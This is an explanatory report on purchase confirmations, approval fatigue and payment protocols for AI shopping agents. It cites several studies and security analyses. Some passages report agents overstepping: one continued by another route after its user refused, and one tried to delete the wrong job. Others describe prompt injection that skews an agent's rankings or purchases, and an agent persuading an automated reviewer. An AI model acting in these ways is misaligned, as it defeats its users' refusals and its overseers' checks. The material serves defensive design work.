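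Even a precise order can be uncertain if it conflicts with an earlier instruction. If the user once told ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks for a lava cake, OpenAI wants the model to check with them first. If they say they want the cake anyway, the model should order it.

The assistant should ask before starting a free trial that renews as a paid subscription, because it should judge an action by what the user will owe if they do nothing further. Suppose a film service is free for 30 days and then charges $15 a month. A user who forgot about the trial for six months after it ended would pay $90. If the assistant asked only when there was a charge that day, it would sign up without the user's approval. If it can turn off renewal at sign-up without ending the trial early, it should offer to do that.

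A restaurant may take no deposit but charge $25 for each guest who doesn't turn up. Booking a table for four would then put $100 of the user's money at risk, so the assistant should ask first unless the user has already seen the fee and told it to book.

If there is no fee, "Book us a table for four at eight on Friday" is enough authority for the assistant to book, although Anthropic's rule would still call for a check. The assistant shouldn't hold tables at three restaurants while the user decides, because each restaurant might turn other diners away, even though the user would lose nothing. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to favor actions that cause little disruption to other people as well as to the user.

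Adding an item to a cart sometimes reserves it. A ticket site, for example, might hold two concert seats for ten minutes. The user owes nothing during that time, so the assistant can usually fill the cart without asking. It needs to ask first if the site charges for the hold or buys the tickets automatically when the hold ends.

If the user hasn't answered after nine minutes, the assistant should let the hold on the seats expire. The user would probably hate to lose them, but hasn't agreed to buy them. The assistant should then tell the user what happened and offer to look for the seats again. If it finds them at a different price, it needs a new approval.

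## Writing a confirmation the user can check

A confirmation protects the user only if it has enough detail for them to notice a mistake. If the assistant asks only "Shall I book it?", someone who wanted a room in March can't tell that the booking is for April. The confirmation has to show how much the user will owe, to whom and on what terms.

### Two ways to ask about Offer B

Suppose the user asked for two nights from Friday 12 March 2027, and the assistant has put Offer B in the cart. A poor confirmation might read:

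> Great choice! Your Lisbon hotel is ready, with flexible cancellation. Only one room left. Shall I lock it in?

A good confirmation would show the details in the left-hand column below, followed by buttons marked "Book for $372", "Change something" and "Don't book". The names and card number are invented.

| What the user sees | What they can catch |
|---|---|
| Hotel Azul, Lisbon: one double room, one guest | The wrong hotel, or a room for too few people |
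| Friday 12 to Sunday 14 March 2027, two nights | The wrong month or number of nights |
| $372 in total, including taxes and fees | Fees missing from the advertised price |
| Visa ending 4417, charged today | A charge to a work card, or one that comes too early |
| Full refund until 6 p.m. Lisbon time on Wednesday 10 March, then none | A deadline that falls before their plans are settled |
| One payment, no renewal | A subscription they didn't want |
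| Sold by Service B, booked through its connected app | A seller they distrust |
| Chosen for you: double bed, no breakfast | A wrong guess |

The poor version leaves out the price, and "your Lisbon hotel" could mean any hotel in the city. "Flexible" could mean a full refund or a $50 fee. "Lock it in" also doesn't make clear that the user will owe money, as "Book for $372" does. For a subscription, the renewal line would also need to include the later charges, such as "$60 today, then $60 every week until you cancel".

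The last row matters because a guess looks the same on the screen as an instruction from the user. Workato's *User confirmation*, a guide to the company's workplace agents, warns that language models fill gaps with plausible but wrong values. If an employee asks to book leave from Monday and gives no end date, the agent may infer one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A shopping assistant should list any guess that affects the cost or could spoil the trip, but can leave out trivial defaults, such as the language of the receipt.

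### Where the facts should come from

The assistant's software should copy these details from the merchant's checkout, because the merchant will charge the card based on that data. Suppose the user asked for a room in March, but the assistant entered April in the booking form by mistake. If its language model writes the confirmation from the conversation, the user will read "March", approve it and get a room in April. If the software copies the date from the checkout instead, the user will see "April" and can stop the booking.

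A model's own account can also be too persuasive, and a shopper reading a fluent summary has no protection against that. When Anthropic built an automated reviewer for its coding agent's actions, it hid the agent's messages so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

Checkout data shows what the merchant will charge, but it can't prove that a hotel room is quiet. If the merchant doesn't state its cancellation terms, the assistant should say so in the confirmation, since a model asked to supply missing terms may invent them. The confirmation should also show the user's original request at the top, so they can compare it with what they are getting.

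Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such details help. Eighty volunteers each received one of four kinds of approval request and judged 12 actions by an agent handling email, documents or procurement. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Approved unsafe actions | Approved legitimate actions | Median time |
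|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. People also became slightly more likely to refuse legitimate actions.

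The extra reading time costs little compared with a lost booking. The best request took about 17 seconds longer than the short one, which costs 9 cents at $20 an hour. If people caught booking errors at the same rates, they would catch 76% with the best request, up from 45% with the short one. That would save about $2.20 per booking on a $360 non-refundable room with a 2% error rate. Real shoppers would probably catch fewer errors, because they wouldn't expect half of their requests to be bad.

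### Urgency, extras and loaded buttons

"Only one room left" may be true, but the user can't check it, and it hurries them when they should be reading the confirmation. If the claim comes from the booking service, the assistant should leave it out or attribute it to the service. A real deadline is useful if the confirmation explains what happens afterward, for example "Service B will hold this price until 6:40 p.m., and then I'll need to check it again."

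A checkout can also have extras already selected. If Service B adds $12 of travel insurance to the $372 room and the assistant shows only the $384 total, the user could easily miss the insurance. The assistant should remove the extra, or offer it on a separate line with its price and "no" as the default.

Many people accept extras they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Among the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 12 accepted $12 of travel insurance and 11 accepted a $25 airport lounge pass. Some may have wanted them, and nobody spent real money. Still, about a third accepted each extra when it was described neutrally, so a seller has a lot to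 gain by adding extras to the confirmation.

The buttons should be equally prominent and neutrally worded. "Secure my deal" beside "No, I'll risk losing it" makes refusal sound foolish. The assistant should also respect a refusal. If the user declines Offer B, it shouldn't book Offer A instead. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent found another way to continue.

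A company that earns a fee on each sale, as Meta plans to with Muse, has a reason to prefer the confirmation wording that gets the most approvals. It should instead choose the wording that helps people catch the most planted errors without making them refuse good orders.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of voice systems have long known how to check details without asking about each one. Nuance's developer guide *Requesting confirmation* uses the example of a coffee order. In an implicit confirmation, the system repeats the choice of drink as it moves on, as in "Next, I need the size of your peppermint latte." In an explicit confirmation, it reads back the whole order and waits for a yes or no.

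Implicit confirmation is faster, but the user may miss an error or feel reluctant to interrupt. Nuance therefore recommends it when the system is confident and a misunderstanding would do little harm. Nuance recommends asking explicitly before a payment or any other action the system can't undo. It also advises confirming related details together, since unnecessary confirmations can double the length of a conversation.

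When the assistant shows search results for the Lisbon trip, it might say "Here are three offers for 12 to 14 March." A user who meant April can then correct the dates before comparing rooms. But silence at that point isn't approval to buy, and the assistant should repeat the dates in the explicit confirmation.

The user should be able to fix one detail without starting again. Google's *Confirmations*, another voice-design guide, tells developers to accept one-step corrections such as "No, 7 AM". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar choice in agent software between approving, editing and rejecting an action. An edit to a purchase can change the price, so if the user adds breakfast, for example, the assistant should fetch the new total and ask again.

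### Approving a whole trip

A trip may need flights, a hotel, an airport transfer and museum tickets, which the user could approve in several ways.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each item | The user sees every price and set of terms | Four interruptions, and no view of the total until the end |
| Approve the whole trip at the start | One interruption | The user agrees before the assistant has found the actual hotel or flight |
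| Approve a plan, then the payments | The user can correct the dates early and still see the final terms | Prices may change between the two approvals |

For a trip, it is usually best for the user to approve the plan first and then the payments, because one wrong date can ruin all four bookings. The plan would cover the dates, the budget and what to book. Once the assistant has filled the carts, a single screen would show the total and each booking's seller, price and cancellation terms. The user could remove the museum tickets without rejecting the rest.

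Research on long computer tasks supports checking partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed that people supervising an agent checked its work, traced errors to their source, corrected them and had the agent redo the later steps. They built a model that places checks to minimize the expected time this process takes. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. But in an earlier part of the study, one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

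People also seem to look more closely at plans than at individual steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Part of the gap may exist because a plan gives people more to disagree with.

When a user approves several payments at once, each one can still fail separately. For example, the airline might charge the user just before the hotel sells out. If the hotel is refundable and the flight isn't, the assistant can reduce this risk by booking the hotel first, then cancelling it for free if the flight booking fails. The payment screen should show the booking order and explain what the assistant will do if a booking fails.

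### How quickly people stop reading

Approval fatigue occurs when users pay less attention to approval requests as they receive more of them. Studies found people ignoring such messages long before AI agents. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users in 2011 for *Android Permissions* and watched 25 others install apps. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the list of permissions an app requested. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed.

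Repetition makes this worse. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on security warnings, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Two seconds is too short to check a hotel, two dates, a price and a refund deadline.

But people do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. For warnings about security certificates, the figure was 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome repeated its warning each time, and the study found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw often.

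Changing how a warning looks can keep people heeding it for longer. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked people's responses to app-permission warnings for three weeks. By the end, nearly 80% of those whose warnings changed appearance were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design each time. A purchase confirmation should probably keep the same layout, so that users know where to find the total, but highlight anything unusual about the order, such as a new seller or a refund deadline tomorrow.

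AI agents have brought the problem back on a larger scale. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that most relied on frequent permission requests, and warned that these could lead people to ignore warnings or grant too much permission. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests, and only three read them carefully.

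Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests, and later put the figure at 97%. Users may have been reading the requests, since most are harmless. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

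Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had a reason to want people to do badly, but they caught so few commands (13.6%) that a test more favorable to them would probably still have shown a serious problem.

A long run of approvals is poor evidence that the user trusts the assistant. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. An assistant shouldn't take ten quick approvals as permission to stop asking.

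### From coding to shopping

Shoppers may do better than these testers. A coding agent can ask for approval dozens of times a day, whereas few people buy that many things. Commands are also harder to judge than a price like "$372" because they can hide much more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that coding agents often show a command without its effect, so a user who approves a short, routine-looking line may be running code hidden in another file. Shoppers also have their own money at stake, while the testers weren't working on their own projects.

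Shopping is harder in other ways. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but a hotel booking for the wrong weekend looks much like a correct one. People have also learned from years of online shopping to press "Buy" without reading the terms.

Coders can also control an agent by watching it work and interrupting it, which shoppers largely can't do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works when a task takes minutes and its steps can be reversed, but a card payment takes seconds. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions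 it sampled were irreversible, and it cautioned that its findings on coding might not apply elsewhere.

There is less evidence on payments themselves. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports laboratory experiments in which fraud warnings made people pause before a mobile payment, most of all when the risk was moderate. A pause gives people a chance to notice a mistake, but they may still miss it.

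### Fewer and better requests

Suppose a user gets three confirmation requests a week, all for purchases, and checks 90% of them properly. The assistant then starts asking about searches and wish lists too, which brings the total to 30 a week, and the user now properly checks only 30%. If a proper check catches any error in the request, the share of purchase errors caught falls from 90% to 30%, even though the purchase requests haven't changed.

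With a 2% error rate and a $360 non-refundable room, the expected loss from missed errors rises from 72 cents to $5.04 per booking. These figures are invented, but the drop in attention is no steeper than the drop from 17% to 5% that Anthropic measured.

So an assistant that asks less often can protect its user better, if it skips the right requests for approval. Software can safely skip them for searches, since searches cost nothing. Letting a model decide which purchases look safe is riskier, because Anthropic's automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making that check the default in most Claude apps. The announcement doesn't mention purchases, so Anthropic's separate promise that Claude will ask before buying now matters more.

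Asking people to review fewer actions doesn't guarantee that they will judge the remaining ones well. In Yan's experiment, participants who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those outside the task. In another group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven outside the task. This group blocked 53.9%. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may have been too few to tire anyone. But half of the second group accepted the $12 insurance. Everyone saw the same descriptions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether more of them would have refused it if the request had said "You didn't ask for this."

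## Making an approval cover one purchase and no more

Even a user who reads every line of a good confirmation approves only what it shows. The charge happens afterward, in software the user can't see. If the assistant holds the user's full card details, nothing in the payment system checks that the charge matches what the user approved.

### Why a "yes" in the chat is weak protection

A card's number, expiry date and security code are usually enough to attempt a charge of any size at any online shop. If the user types "Yes, book Offer B" and the assistant enters those details on Service B's website, the bank might receive a request for $372, $390 or $3,720, and it can't tell which amount the user approved.

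The assistant might make an unapproved charge by repeating an order after a dropped connection, or by following a hidden instruction on a web page and paying a different shop. Service B might add a fee after the user has agreed, or keep the card number and charge it again next month. Telling the assistant to spend only what the user approved may prevent some of its own mistakes, but it doesn't affect what the shop does with the card number.

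A payment token stands in for the card details, and a payment company can limit the token by amount, merchant and time. The company can then refuse a charge outside those limits, whether the assistant or the shop caused it.

### A token for one order

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, the standard behind Instant Checkout, uses a separate token for each order. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* explains how the token works:

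1. The user saves a card in ChatGPT and approves an order there.
2. OpenAI sends the card details to the company that processes the shop's payments, along with a set of limits.
3. The processor returns a token.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which uses it to take the payment.

The specification requires six limits. For Offer B they might look like this, with an invented expiry time:

| Limit | Setting for Offer B | Charge it blocks |
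|---|---|---|
| Use | One time | Another charge next month |
| Maximum amount | 372 | A higher total |
| Currency | US dollars | 372 euros |
| Merchant | Service B | A charge by another shop |
| Checkout session | The one the user approved | A different order at Service B |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after approval | A late charge |

The processor can check a charge against these limits, but it can't verify that the limits match what the user wanted. OpenAI's request has fields for the card, the limits, the billing address and fraud signals, but none for proof of the user's approval. If OpenAI's software set the maximum at $400 by mistake, the processor would accept a $390 charge.

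A shop normally receives only the token, although a large retailer with its own secure card vault may receive the card details directly. OpenAI sends the card number straight to the processor, so the language model doesn't need it.

Each request in the protocol also carries a key to guard against accidental repeats. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells merchants to send the same order twice with the same key and check that the result is the same. An assistant that retries after a dropped connection should therefore book only one room.

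Stripe's Link moves the approval out of the chat. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that the agent sends Link a spending request, which the user approves on Link's website or in its phone app. Link then gives the agent a token or a one-time card number, and can limit either by amount, currency and merchant. An agent that misread "maybe" as "yes" couldn't pay, because the user would still have to approve the request in Link. But the agent supplies the description the user reads there, so a wrong description could still mislead them.

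### A substitute card number

A shop can accept an Agentic Commerce Protocol token only if its systems support the protocol, and few shops joined Instant Checkout. ChatGPT Wallet avoids this problem by giving OpenAI's agent a substitute card number that works in an ordinary checkout. A purchase goes as follows:

1. The user adds a card once, through a secure form instead of the chat.
2. The agent finds the item and prepares the checkout.
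3. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, along with any shipping or recurring-payment terms that are available.
4. The user approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check.
5. The card network issues a substitute number with its own security code and expiry date.
6. The agent pays with that number, and the charge goes to the user's real card.

The face or fingerprint check is stronger than a typed "yes" because a language model can misread or invent a "yes" but can't supply the user's face or fingerprint, so an instruction hidden on a hotel page can't complete the purchase by itself. But the check proves only that the user was there, and people who unlock their phones the same way all day may approve a purchase just as automatically.

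Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card number, so thieves who break into the merchant's records won't find it there. Perez reported that the agent gives the merchant the shipping address and contact details it needs for the order. Myle adds in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments* that OpenAI may receive the substitute number and limited card information.

The card issuer and the merchant can each still refuse the purchase. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, merchants' fraud systems may reject legitimate orders because many retailers have tuned them to stop automated checkouts.

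The limits on the substitute number are less clear. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* describes it as single-use. Help Net Security and The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* mention its expiry date but don't call it single-use, and none of the three describes a cap at the approved total. When Visa announced its work with OpenAI in June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported that Visa would tie its tokens to a specific agent. That should make a stolen token harder for anyone else to use, but it doesn't limit what that agent spends.

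An agent that fills in a checkout page can also misread it. Shopify has reduced this risk with three tools for agents that run in the buyer's browser, according to The Paypers. The agent uses one to inspect the checkout, one to change details such as the address or delivery option, and one to place the order after the buyer has authorized it. It gets the total as data instead of reading it from a screenshot. These tools don't restrict the card, so the user still needs a limited token. The assistant should make any changes, such as switching to faster delivery, before it asks for approval.

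### Linked records of the cart and the charge

With the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the payment processor has to trust OpenAI about what the user approved. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives each company a signed record, called a mandate, to check. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers the charge. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes AP2's first version, which used an "intent mandate" for the user's request and a "cart mandate" for the chosen items.

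Under the current version, 0.2, a user who is present would book Offer B in these steps, adapted from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

1. The agent fills the cart, and Service B returns a digitally signed checkout for the room at $372.
2. The agent selects a payment method from the user's credential provider, the company that supplies the user's payment details.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.
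4. The trusted surface shows the contents to the user, confirms the user's identity, and signs both mandates if the user agrees.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. Service B checks the Checkout Mandate against its current cart and starts the payment.
7. Service B's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.

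Both mandates contain the same hash, a short string that software calculates from the signed checkout. If anyone changed the price from $372 to $390, or the month from March to April, the hash would change and the later checks should fail. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires each company to run its checks in ordinary code, even if the company uses a language model for the rest of the sale.

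The agent knows the items and the total, but AP2 is designed to keep card data from it. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate. The payment companies receive the Payment Mandate, which specifies the payee, amount and payment method. It identifies the checkout by its fingerprint, so the payment companies don't need the list of items.

These checks are less independent when one company plays several roles. AP2 lets the assistant's maker provide the trusted surface and sign the mandates with its own key instead of the user's. The other companies can then confirm that the assistant's maker signed the mandates, but they have to trust that it showed the user the right screen.

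### The $372 approval and the $18 fee

Suppose the user approves Offer B at $372, and the token has a $372 cap. Service B then adds an $18 cleaning fee and tries to charge $390. The processor refuses the charge, so the user has paid nothing. The assistant has to ask again, for example:

> Service B added an $18 cleaning fee, so the payment failed and your room isn't booked. The total is now $390, still with free cancellation. Offer A is $360 with no refund.

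The buttons could read "Book for $390", "Switch to Offer A" and "Don't book".

The user's original $400 ceiling only limited the search, so the fact that $390 is under it doesn't mean the assistant should get a token for a larger amount without asking.

The fee also changes which offer is cheaper for some users, because Offer B now costs $30 more than Offer A instead of $12. The two offers now cost the same on average when the chance of cancelling is 7.7% (30/390), up from 3.2%. A user with a 10% chance of cancelling would still pay less on average with Offer B, at $351. For a user with a 5% chance, the fee raises the average cost of Offer B from $353.40 to $370.50, which makes Offer A cheaper.

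If a company set the cap a little above the approved total, fewer payments would fail, but users could be charged more than they approved. With a $400 cap, the $390 charge would go through, and the user would learn about the fee from the receipt. Shops might also discover how much they could add without causing a failure.

With AP2, the fingerprint of Service B's revised checkout would not match the one in the mandates, so Service B's own software should stop the order before the charge. With ChatGPT Wallet, the result depends on whether the card network caps the substitute number at $372. If it doesn't, OpenAI's software has to detect the new total before the agent submits the order.

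None of these designs can stop the hotel from asking for the $18 at the front desk, so the assistant needs to find out about fees due on arrival before it asks for approval.

### What no token prevents

Fortune (2026) listed three worries that banks and retailers have about AI agents: a customer might overspend, the agent might buy the wrong item, or the customer might deny authorizing the purchase. A capped token limits overspending, and a signed mandate can provide evidence if the customer disputes the charge, but buying the wrong item is harder to prevent.

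Suppose the user wanted a room in March, but the assistant entered April and the user approved the booking without noticing. An Agentic Commerce Protocol token still works, because the price, seller and checkout session are all correct. AP2's checks also pass, because the signed checkout lists April and both mandates carry its fingerprint. The signatures guarantee that the user gets the booking they approved, even though it is for the wrong month.

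A wrong description causes the same problem. If the assistant describes a room as quiet and it is above a nightclub, the payment still goes through. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol specifies whether the product delivered matches its description. Neither protocol sets out what evidence a person needs to approve a purchase.

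An important term can be missing from the signed record, because AP2 doesn't specify what a merchant's checkout must contain. The assistant recommended Offer B for its free cancellation. If Service B's checkout leaves out the refund deadline, the user's signature doesn't cover it. The assistant should check for the deadline and warn the user if it is missing.

An attacker can exploit this weakness. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them high-risk. They found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. One of the high-risk threats is text in a product catalog or tool result that misleads the agent before anyone signs anything.

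In an experiment on AP2's first version, Debi and colleagues used malicious content to manipulate an agent's product rankings and leak user data, despite the signed mandates. If a hidden instruction made the assistant recommend a worse room at the same $372, the purchase would still pass every payment check, so the ranking needs protection too.

### Gaps between the cart and the payment

Researchers have also found weaknesses in AP2's link between the cart and the payment. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026) examined replays, in which someone uses the same mandate for more than one payment, and context-binding failures, in which a mandate made for one transaction works for another. It proposes cancelling each mandate after one use and checking that it matches the transaction. The study found that both measures are necessary because each catches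 failures that the other misses.

Google released version 0.2 in April with defenses against replay. Aviv and colleagues explain that a Payment Mandate now fails verification if someone uses it with a different checkout, because the fingerprints don't match. In theory, this ties the payment to the cart when the user approves the final checkout.

The software that performs the checks can still leave one out. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 previously undocumented problems in four protocols, including ten in AP2 and five in the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The team built mathematical models of the protocols and used a program called Tamarin to search for sequences of permitted steps that end in a security failure.

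One of the AP2 problems affects the link between cart and payment. AP2's software kit lets a developer verify a payment without specifying which final checkout it should match. The kit accepted a payment that referred to a different checkout when the researchers left that detail out, and rejected the same payment when they included it. The obvious fix is to make the comparison compulsory. The researchers tested mandates for a purchase made while the user is away, so the result doesn't prove that the same mistake would occur when the user approves the final checkout.

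The Agentic Commerce Protocol has a similar gap. Before approving a charge, a bank may ask the cardholder to prove their identity. The protocol doesn't require the result of that check to include the merchant, the amount or the checkout session, so the result alone can't show which purchase the user verified. The protocol's MCP version also has an optional key for identifying repeated orders, and in the researchers' model, repeating an order without it could repeat the payment.

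Jiang and colleagues caution that some working systems may not have these flaws, because a payment company may run extra checks. Sample code still matters, since developers often copy it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found further flaws in AP2's sample code for version 0.2, including one in the timing of token redemption. It also found gaps in the specification itself, such as unenforced limits on who may receive the money.

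*ActWithin* (2026) reports that AP2's documentation was still at version 0.2 on 20 November 2026, so no later version had by then closed the gaps that researchers found over the summer. The developers may have fixed the code without changing the version number. Jiang and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all four protocols and said that several issues were still being investigated or fixed.

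### Standards work at the FIDO Alliance

When Google released version 0.2 of AP2, it also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys, which let people sign in without a password. Google therefore no longer controls AP2's future alone. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, AP2 still had a pre-release version number.

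Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that two FIDO groups are working on standards for agents. One covers how users delegate actions to an agent and how a service can tell the user's own actions from the agent's. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, a company behind the rival Agentic Commerce Protocol. The other covers payments, and its chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. It is reviewing AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a system from Mastercard and Google for keeping a shared record of what the user approved.

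The card industry is also working on this problem. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework for purchases by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized, information they don't routinely exchange today. A bank with that information could compare Service B's $390 charge with the $372 the user approved, even if the token had no cap.

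## Allowing purchases while the user is away

A user who approves Offer B has seen the room, the dates and the $372 total. But a user who wants two concert tickets the moment they go on sale may be asleep or on a plane when the assistant finds them. That user can only give a standing permission, which sets limits in advance and lets the assistant buy within them without asking again. The user gives up the chance to notice a wrong date on the final screen, so the limits have to rule out mistakes the user would have caught.

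### Signing limits instead of a cart

In AP2, the user can sign "open" versions of the two mandates, which contain limits where the finished cart and payment would be. The sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows a payment of up to $200 to one shop and expires after an hour. The matching checkout sample names a single product, a limited-edition sneaker in a women's size 9. The purchase then works like this, according to AP2:

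1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants it to buy.
2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the user, checks a fingerprint or similar, and signs both open mandates. These name the agent's signing key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without it.
3. The user leaves. The agent later finds the sneaker for $199 and fills a cart, and the shop signs the checkout.
4. The agent completes, or "closes", both mandates by adding the details of this purchase, and signs them with its own key.
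5. The credential provider compares the payment with the user's payment limits, and the shop compares the cart with the user's shopping limits. The payment then goes through as it does when the user is present.

If the shop can't tell whether the cart fits the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final version.

| Limit | Example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | One named shop | The shop and the credential provider |
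| Items | One pair in a given size | The shop |
| Amount | At most $200 per payment | The credential provider |
| Running total | At most $300 in all | The credential provider |
| Frequency | Once a week, up to four times | The credential provider |
| Payment date | Between 1 and 31 January | The credential provider |
| Payment method | One named card | The credential provider |

The card network, if it takes part, makes the same checks as the credential provider. But only the shop, which wants the sale, checks the items. If the shop accepted a cart with the wrong sneaker, the payment companies wouldn't notice, because they don't receive the item list. Someone would have to compare the signed records later to find the mismatch.

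An agent that tried three ticket sites at once might buy six tickets instead of two. AP2 therefore forbids the agent to use an open mandate again until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. The frequency limit appears to be the exception, since it exists to let an agent reuse a mandate. Payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

AP2's design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and its *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every language model as a potential attacker. The limits are meant to cap the damage, so a misled agent could still choose badly but couldn't spend $2,000 on a $200 mandate. But AP2 defines no limit on the delivery address, so the assistant's software should lock the address separately. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could have the sneakers sent to someone else.

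### Budgets in Link and ChatGPT Wallet

Stripe advertises something close to a standing permission for Link. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* offers users the choice to approve each purchase or to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest." But according to Link's help page, users approve the amount of every purchase with a face scan, fingerprint or passkey. The developer instructions in Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* also describe one approved request per purchase, and Hill presented spending limits as a plan. Users should assume Link will ask each time unless it shows them a budget to approve.

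CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) confirms that ChatGPT Wallet launched without standing permissions. OpenAI expects users to eventually pre-approve purchases by spending limit, category or time period. According to The Paypers, OpenAI plans extra safeguards based on biometric checks and records of what the user authorized.

Category is the hardest of OpenAI's three planned limits to enforce. A supermarket may sell televisions and gift cards as well as groceries. If the software classifies the shop instead of the items, a "groceries" permission would cover all three.

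### Limits that a computer can and can't check

Software can compare a price, shop, date or running total with a number or a list and get the same answer every time. But a language model has to interpret phrases like "a good hotel" or "a similar brand". It might do so sensibly, but a payment company has nothing to compare the model's choice with.

An assistant can often turn a vague instruction into a checkable one before the user signs.

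| Instruction | Checkable version | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "Two tickets near the stage, up to $1,000" | Two tickets in sections the user picked, $1,000 including fees | Whether a pillar blocks the view |
| "A good hotel in Lisbon" | Any of four hotels the user picked, with dates and a maximum total | Whether the room is quiet |
| "My usual coffee or a similar brand" | The usual coffee or either of two named alternatives | Whether a third brand would do |
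| "These shoes if they drop below $100" | The product number and size, under $100 with delivery | Whether the user still wants them |

The checkable versions are less flexible. AP2 identifies items by exact product number, and the cart has to match the whole list. If the shop has the shoes but not the socks, the agent can't buy the shoes alone, and it can't split the list between two orders. This is annoying, but safer than letting the agent decide what counts as close enough.

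Even precise limits on price and dates can allow the wrong purchase. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of an agent that books Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. When the agent repeats the task back, it should therefore show the country, and the airport if there is a flight, instead of just repeating "Paris".

### What a $3,000 holiday budget approves

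PYMNTS uses a similar case to explain the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording the terms of purchases by agents. A consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. The agent might buy a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges.

Here are two invented trips that both fit the budget:

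| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | $1,100, non-refundable | $1,280, refundable |
| Hotel | $1,400, non-refundable | $1,500, free cancellation |
| Insurance | $90 | none |
| Total | $2,590 | $2,780 |
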